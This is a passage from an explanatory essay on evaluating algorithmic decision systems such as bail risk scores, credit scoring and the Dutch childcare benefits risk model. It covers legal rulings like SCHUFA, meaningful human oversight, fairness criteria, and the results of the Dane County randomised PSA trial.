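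A bail judge has far more control than those officers, since no tool can order a detention. Judges may use a recommendation to protect themselves from blame, as some in Kentucky seem to have done. Whether a person in the loop takes the blame or passes it on probably depends on how much power they had beforehand.

### What the modeller owes the decision-maker

A fairer way to assign responsibility is to ask what each party could know and change. Scantamburlo and colleagues divide the work between a prediction-modeller, who builds the model, and a decision-maker, who chooses how to act on its output. In a bank, these might be the data science team and the managers who set lending policy. The modeller and the decision-maker often belong to different companies.

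In this account, the decision-maker is ultimately responsible for fair decisions, and chooses the fairness measure and how much profit to give up for it. The modeller usually lacks the authority and the knowledge of the setting to make those choices, but has a duty to give the decision-maker the information needed to make them well.

| | The decision-maker specifies | The modeller provides |
|---|---|---|
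| For any decision | The outcome to predict | The model, its performance, and a way to convert its scores into probabilities |
| For a decision with a group fairness requirement | Also, which groups to compare | Also, a separate conversion for each group, and how each group's probabilities are spread |

Suppose a score of 70 means a 75% chance of repayment in group A but only 60% in group B. If equal numbers of people in each group have that score, using one repayment estimate for everyone would give 67.5%. A bank that earns 20 on a repaid loan and loses 40 on a default should lend above 67%, so it would lend to both groups. Without knowing why, it would gain an average of 5 on each loan to group A and lose an average of 4 on each loan to group B.

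The bank also needs to know how each group's probabilities are spread, because the same cut-off can accept very different shares of two groups. It can't foresee this from the model's overall accuracy alone.

The modeller can instead build a fairness requirement into the model. The decision-maker then has to state the requirement in advance and, with some methods, also fix the decision rule. If the bank later changes its threshold, the model may no longer produce the result the bank asked for.

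Scantamburlo and colleagues call their list a minimum. Evidence from courts and agencies suggests that a court also needs to know whether the model predicts crimes or arrests, which people had no recorded outcomes, and what treatment the others received. Without these facts, the court could apply a well-chosen rule to a misleading probability.

Having only two roles creates a larger problem. In a public agency, the managers who choose a threshold are rarely the officials who see the applicants. If "decision-maker" covers both groups, a caseworker can end up answering for a rule that someone else wrote. In Kentucky, legislators wrote the recommendations and judges set bail. It is therefore better to treat the person who sets the rule and the person who applies it as separate parties, each responsible for what they could change.

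### When producing a score counts as a decision

When one company supplies predictions and another makes the decisions, nobody may be answerable for the result. The supplier can say that it only makes predictions, and its customer can say that it doesn't know how they work. The European Union's highest court considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the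 decision. The SCHUFA case was the EU Court of Justice's first opportunity to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

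The Court rejected that defence. It held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met:

- **There is a decision.** The Court read this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
- **It rests solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's calculation met this condition because it was automated profiling.
- **It has legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

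So producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that, under a narrower reading, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't because it generally lacked the information. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law properly authorised the scoring.

The Court reached its conclusion by looking at what lenders did with the score. It agreed in effect that the score mattered because of its use, which fits the claim by Scantamburlo and colleagues that a prediction affects people only through a decision rule. The conclusion may seem to contradict them because the Court also made the company that produced the score answerable.

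As a result, SCHUFA's duties depend partly on how its customers behave. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60. The first almost certainly draws strongly on the score, but the second may not, and the judgment doesn't set a percentage at which a bank counts as doing so. Refusal rates are also imperfect evidence, because a bank may have refused applicants after finding the same unpaid debts that lowered their scores.

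The Court dealt with secrecy more directly in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people have a right to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted. Its first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

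The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Earlier that month, the political camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

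### How much human involvement is enough

Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing an application. An employee looks at the file for 20 seconds and confirms the refusal, and does the same in 99 of every 100 such cases. A person has made each final decision, but it would be strange if a 20-second review removed all the applicant's protections.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The UK data protection regulator had already said, in guidance that Green quotes, that a human rubber stamp is not enough. The involvement of the employee in the example would probably not count as meaningful.

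The Act also relaxes the rules for decisions that count as solely automated. It keeps strict limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. It generally permits the rest if people can learn about the decisions, give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. The test of meaningful human involvement therefore now mostly determines who gets these safeguards, and less often whether the automation is allowed.

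A high rate of agreement with an algorithm can't show whether an employee's involvement is meaningful, since most of the recommendations may be right. A regulator would learn more by checking what the employee could see, how long each case took, and whether anyone had the authority and a realistic opportunity to disagree.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first written, covers systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one, and legislators avoided the word "solely". A substantial factor includes output that assists the decision and could alter its outcome, so the employee's 20 seconds would not affect whether the law applied. Someone who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators have since postponed the law, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of a different way to define which decisions are covered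 than as a guide to what companies must do now.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design and use high-risk systems, which include many of those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

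This resembles the division of duties between modeller and decision-maker. It also requires the employee's managers to do more than install an override button. But Green's criticism still applies in part, because a person who knows about automation bias may be no better at resisting it. Article 14 is about what the system enables people to do. An agency could satisfy much of it with good documentation and training, and still not know whether its staff catch important errors.

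These duties don't apply yet. The Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes postpone the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

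### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people had the last word at every stage of a system that wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores.

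The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality in the model. Whether an applicant was Dutch was one of the risk indicators, although the tax authority didn't need this information to assess risk. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications weren't told why the scores were high. They had authority over the case but couldn't tell whether the applicant's nationality had raised the score.

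What happened next depended on rules outside the model. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and a mother could prove she had paid €1,700 of her €2,000 share. Under the "all or nothing" rule, she owed the full €10,000, although a proportionate rule would have had her repay only €250 because she had accounted for 97.5% of the cost.

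This rule made small mistakes by the model and by parents ruinous. If a high score had led only to a request for a missing receipt, a false positive would have taken a family an hour to resolve. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection of families less discriminatory, but the selected families would still have faced the same demands. The tax authority also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them an affordable repayment plan.

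The right to object did little to help parents. The National Ombudsman examined 232 families' cases in 2017 and found that the tax authority had stopped their payments without proper grounds and taken far too long to deal with their objections. That year one of the tax authority's legal advisers wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers didn't follow the advice. Parents who reached the courts usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the "all or nothing" rule.

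A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It held the tax authority and ministers responsible. It also held Parliament responsible for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding a harsh practice that the law didn't strictly require. The government resigned the following month.

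The score did not cause the whole scandal. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, in which officials treated an agency's clients as a group. This limits what can be concluded about algorithms from the case but makes it a better test of human oversight, because officials and judges treated families harshly whether or not a model had selected them.

The case also complicates Green's proposal. An elected parliament had approved the benefits law, and a tough line on fraud had broad support, so democratic review alone might not have protected an unpopular group. But parliament never reviewed the risk model, and a published justification might have revealed the use of nationality years earlier.

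The individual hearing that parents lacked could have made a difference at several points. An official could have asked for the missing receipt, or a judge could have asked whether €10,000 was a reasonable penalty for a €300 gap. In October 2019, before Parliament had changed the law, the Council of State reinterpreted it and ruled that the tax authority could reduce its demands in proportion to what parents had paid.

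## How to evaluate the whole decision system

An audit of the Dutch tax authority's risk model could have revealed its use of nationality, but would have missed the "all or nothing" rule that turned a €300 gap into a €10,000 debt, because that rule wasn't in the model. To catch both problems, an evaluator needs criteria that cover goals, rules, officials and appeals as well as the model.

### Criteria and what they require

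Selbst and colleagues want designers to answer five questions before they build anything, one for each abstraction trap. They don't attach a measurement to every question, but a county considering a pretrial score could use these:

| Question | What the county could measure |
|---|---|
| Is a tool appropriate here at all? | How many people it could release by changing a rule instead, and how well judges do now |
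| Will the tool change the setting in a predictable way? | Judges' decisions before a pilot, during it and a year later |
| Does it allow for the procedural and disputed sides of fairness? | How often defence lawyers contest a score, and how often the court corrects one |
| Does it fit this county? | Accuracy and calibration on local cases, by group |
| Does the evaluation include the people who act on the score? | Overrides and final decisions, by group |

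A developer with local records could answer the fourth question without entering a courtroom. The others require information about the court.

Narayanan divides decision-making in large organisations into three levels: values and goals, the policies meant to achieve them, and adjudication, in which someone applies a policy to a particular person.

Organisations often don't state their goals. Narayanan cites Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank values in the abstract and instead choose between concrete policies that combine them in different ways. Developers have to make the goal explicit, because they must choose what a model will predict or maximise. Narayanan says the move to algorithms in organ transplants put utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, ahead of other moral considerations with little public debate. An evaluator can check who chose the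 goal, whether they had the authority to choose it, and whether the public could find out.

Narayanan wants more cost-benefit analysis of policies, including burdens that studies usually ignore, such as staff time spent on oversight and appeals. Suppose a new model cuts an agency's errors from 800 a year to 750 but is harder to explain, so each of 2,000 appeals takes ten minutes longer. The agency spends an extra 333 hours, or almost seven hours for each error it avoids. It might do more good by using that time to reach eligible people who never apply. Narayanan accepts that such analysis can mislead, because freedom has no market price and a good total can hide a heavy loss for one group.

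An evaluation of adjudication should include procedural measures, such as how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often the agency corrects its errors. Suppose two agencies each wrongly stop payments to 100 families. One restores all the payments after a week, and the other takes a year. Their false positive rates may be identical, but families lose 100 weeks of payments in total at the first agency and 5,200 at the second.

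### Choosing a fairness test

These criteria don't determine which statistical measure of fairness the final decisions should satisfy. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, argue that the choice depends on what justifies treating people differently.

The evaluator first names the justifier, *J*, which is whatever makes it right for some people to end up better off than others, such as need or merit. The next step is to choose the groups to compare, *A*, and to measure the benefit or harm each person receives, *U*. Decisions are fair to the groups if people with the same justifier have the same chances, whichever group they belong to:

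$$P(U=u\mid J=j,A=a)=P(U=u\mid J=j,A=b)$$

To illustrate the problem, Loi and colleagues describe a fallible grader who marks 606 exam papers, half from Buddhist students and half from Muslim students. Every paper deserves either an A or a B.

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers given an A | 3, of which 2 deserved it | 300, of which 200 deserved it |
| Papers given a B | 300, of which 200 deserved it | 3, of which 2 deserved it |
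| A-quality papers given an A | 2 of 102 | 200 of 201 |

Each grade is right two-thirds of the time in both groups, so the grades satisfy sufficiency. But if the quality of a paper is what justifies its grade, we should compare students who wrote equally good papers. A Buddhist student with an A-quality paper has a 2% chance of an A, while a Muslim student with an equally good paper is almost certain to get one. In this case fairness requires separation, which the grades violate.

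Sufficiency may be the right test in other cases. Suppose a clinic tells some patients that they don't have a disease. Patients with the same result have an equal claim to rely on it, and they care whether they are actually healthy. The clinic treats two groups fairly if this result is right equally often in both. Loi and colleagues prove that separation and sufficiency correspond to incompatible interpretations of their principle, and accept that neither may be the right test in most cases.

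Someone might hold that only what a defendant would do if released can justify pretrial detention. An evaluator who takes this view would compare how many days harmless defendants in each group spend in jail. That comparison requires jail records, risk labels, and an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

The principle can't settle a dispute about the justifier. For example, Virginia's judges gave young people shorter sentences, and anyone who thinks lower blame justifies this would have to compare people who were equally to blame. The principle also compares groups only with each other. A court that jailed 60% of harmless defendants in every group would pass, so an evaluator also has to count total harm.

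### Which comparison a study makes

A study can compare three ways of deciding: a person alone, an algorithm alone, and a person with the algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that the result of one comparison doesn't determine the results of the others. A tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, perhaps because the judges ignore it.

A tool can also improve people's decisions and still do better alone, so the choice of benchmark matters. A meta-analysis from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, covered in Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*, compared combinations of people and AI with the better of the two alone, a harder benchmark than people alone. On average, the combinations did significantly worse, with losses in tasks that involved making decisions, according to the abstract on The Living Library.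 They did better where people alone had outperformed the AI.

Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky, isolates the effect of a recommendation. But the judges have a score for everyone, so the comparison can't show whether they would detain more or fewer people without the tool. It also can't show whether the recommendation improved their decisions.

To learn what the tool itself changes, researchers need similar cases in which the judge has no score. If courts adopt a tool at different times, researchers can compare early and late adopters, but they must assume that the courts would otherwise have followed similar trends. Randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the score avoids that assumption. It also works where the law requires a person to make the decision, because the judge still decides every case.

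### The Dane County trial

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and other universities ran such a trial in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered each case as it arrived. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history; if it was odd, the judge decided without the printout. Imai and colleagues explain that only this employee knew which numbers were coming next, so prosecutors could not influence which group a case joined.

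The judges at these hearings are court commissioners. The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over an alleged assault on his fiancée. The commissioner called it a close call and ordered a signature bond, saying that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

The most detailed analyses use interim data from the first year of cases, with a year of follow-up. They include only each person's first case, which leaves 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. About 79% of the defendants were men and 47% were non-white.

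The share of people given cash bail was almost the same with the score (25.6%) as without it (25.2%). But the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the score and 69.9% without it. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge ordered a signature bond in 48% of cases with the score and 57% without it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases with the score and 15% without it. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so comparing only the overall bail rates would not have revealed them.

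To learn whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues ask what each defendant would have done on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble, and the court can observe that trouble. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. The court can't observe this error because the defendant wasn't given a signature bond.

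Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the change in false positives without knowing their number. The two halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Each of them either gets a signature bond, which is a true negative, or gets cash bail, which is a false positive. If true negatives are more common when the judge has the score, false positives must be less common by the same amount:

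$$\text{FP}_{\text{with score}}-\text{FP}_{\text{without}}=\text{TN}_{\text{without}}-\text{TN}_{\text{with score}}$$

The counts for new criminal activity in Imai and colleagues' version of the data show how this works.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
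| All cases | 943 | 948 |

True negatives are 0.7 percentage points more common with the score, so false positives should be 0.7 points less common. False negatives are 1.1 points less common. The score therefore appears to have reduced the error rate by about 1.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval for this simple calculation runs from about 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use slightly updated data and adjust for facts about each case. They find no statistically significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime, either overall or by race or gender. They therefore find no evidence that the score made decisions more accurate, but this doesn't prove that the score had no effect.

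The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision, but a defendant who hears that he has a low score might behave differently. The commissioner in the Associated Press story mentioned the PSA at the hearing, so some defendants probably knew about it, though any effect on their behaviour is likely to be small. The judge might also have learned from the printouts which facts to look for and used that knowledge in cases without a printout, which would make the measured effect too small.

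No bail decision in the trial was made by the PSA alone, but the researchers could calculate what the formula would have recommended for every defendant. In the half of cases where the judge did not see the score, 195 people received signature bonds when the formula would have recommended cash bail, so the records show how they behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail when the formula would have recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on one. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the formula.

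Even so, following the formula would clearly have produced more false positives than the judge did, especially for non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that, for missed court dates, the judge was the better choice if a false positive was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100, although at many ratios the data were inconclusive.

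This tests the county's formula more than the scores it uses. The formula recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it, and a more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge and made more errors overall. Llama 3 is now an old model, so the result may not apply to current ones.

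**Results by group.** Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men who appeared risky. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Non-white defendants | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| White defendants | 23.4% | 25.0% |

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12 percentage points, while the racial gap shrank from 3.9 to 1.3 points. Both changes are small enough to have happened by chance. The PSA doesn't use gender, so an auditor who checked only its inputs would have had little reason to expect a wider gender gap.

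The full trial had similar results, according to the summary in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. The researchers found no statistically significant change in new violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

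Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk people from low-risk people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. The other is that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

The second explanation also shows a weakness in measuring accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would also commit it on cash bail. A judge could therefore become more accurate by this measure without preventing any crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only what would happen on a signature bond, and explain that considering outcomes under both decisions would require stronger assumptions.

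Dane County expanded its use of the PSA without waiting for the trial's final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the PSA would be available for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results four years later, in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*. A county can make a trial more useful by agreeing in advance which results would lead it to keep, change or drop the tool.

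### An audit of overrides

Most courts will never run an experiment, but any court that records its recommendations and final decisions can find out where a disparity arises. Suppose a court hears the cases of 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. The tool recommends detention for 300 people in group A and 200 in group B. Of those recommended for release, the judge detains 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Of those recommended for detention, the judge releases 10% in group A and 25% in group B.

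| | Group A | Group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for detention | 300 | 200 | 10 points |
| Detained despite a release recommendation | +140 | +80 | 6 points |
| Released despite a detention recommendation | −30 | −50 | 2 points |
| **Detained in the end** | **410 (41%)** | **230 (23%)** | **18 points** |

The tool's recommendations account for 10 of the 18 points, and the judge's overrides add the other 8. Harsher overrides add 6 points because the judge makes more of them in group A, and lenient overrides add 2 because the judge makes fewer of them there.

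These figures are an accurate count of what happened, but they don't predict what would happen if the court changed something. If the judge overrode recommendations in group A at group B's current rates, the judge would detain 70 of the 700 people recommended for release and 225 of the 300 recommended for detention. Group A's detention rate would fall to 29.5%, and the gap would shrink by 11.5 points, rather than the 8 points given by the count. The count gives a smaller figure because group A has fewer release recommendations to override harshly than group B, and more detention recommendations to override leniently.

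The split also can't show that anyone discriminated. The judge may have known about threats to witnesses in group A that the tool didn't take into account, or may have held group A to a harsher standard. The 10-point gap in recommendations could reflect a real difference in risk, heavier policing of group A, or both. The split can't show whether the tool made the gap worse, either. If the judge had detained 45% of group A and 20% of group B before the court adopted the tool, the gap would have fallen from 25 points to 18.

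Outcomes help with only some of these questions. The court can find out what happened to the 80 people the judge released against a recommendation to detain, but not what the 220 people the judge detained against a recommendation to release would have done. For those 220 cases, it could start by requiring a written reason for each override and comparing the reasons across groups.

Small courts also have to allow for chance. With 100 people in each group and the same rates, the judge would make 14 harsher overrides in group A and 8 in group B, a difference that would not be statistically significant.

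### What an audit of the model can certify

An audit of the model alone has practical advantages over a study of the whole system. An auditor can run it before the tool affects anyone and repeat it easily whenever the developer changes the model. The Dane County trial took more than six years to produce its final results, and a developer could have replaced a model several times in that time.

Such audits can also lead to improvements. Narayanan lists cases in which evidence of bias prompted action. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. In both cases the problem was in the software, so changing or abandoning it made sense.

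An audit of the model can also save a county from running a long experiment with a weak tool. If people with high scores miss court only slightly more often than people with low scores, judges have little to gain from the scores. Dane County could have checked this in advance by scoring old cases, at least for defendants who had been free before trial. But the check would not have revealed that bail deterred few people, because auditing the model doesn't measure the effects of bail.

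An audit needs to test a tool's accuracy as well as differences between groups, because a hiring tool that scored applicants at random would show no bias on average but would be useless for choosing whom to hire. Narayanan notes that companies selling hiring software have publicised their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent audits of whether their tools predict job performance.

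An auditor can certify how accurate and well calibrated a particular version of a model was for specific groups, on cases from a particular place and period. The auditor can also report how many people in each group the tool would recommend for detention at a given cut-off. To estimate how many would actually be detained, the auditor has to make an assumption about how judges will respond to the tool.

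In the override example, swapping the judge's override rates between the two groups would not change the results of an audit of the model. But the judge would then detain 29.5% of group A and 34% of group B.
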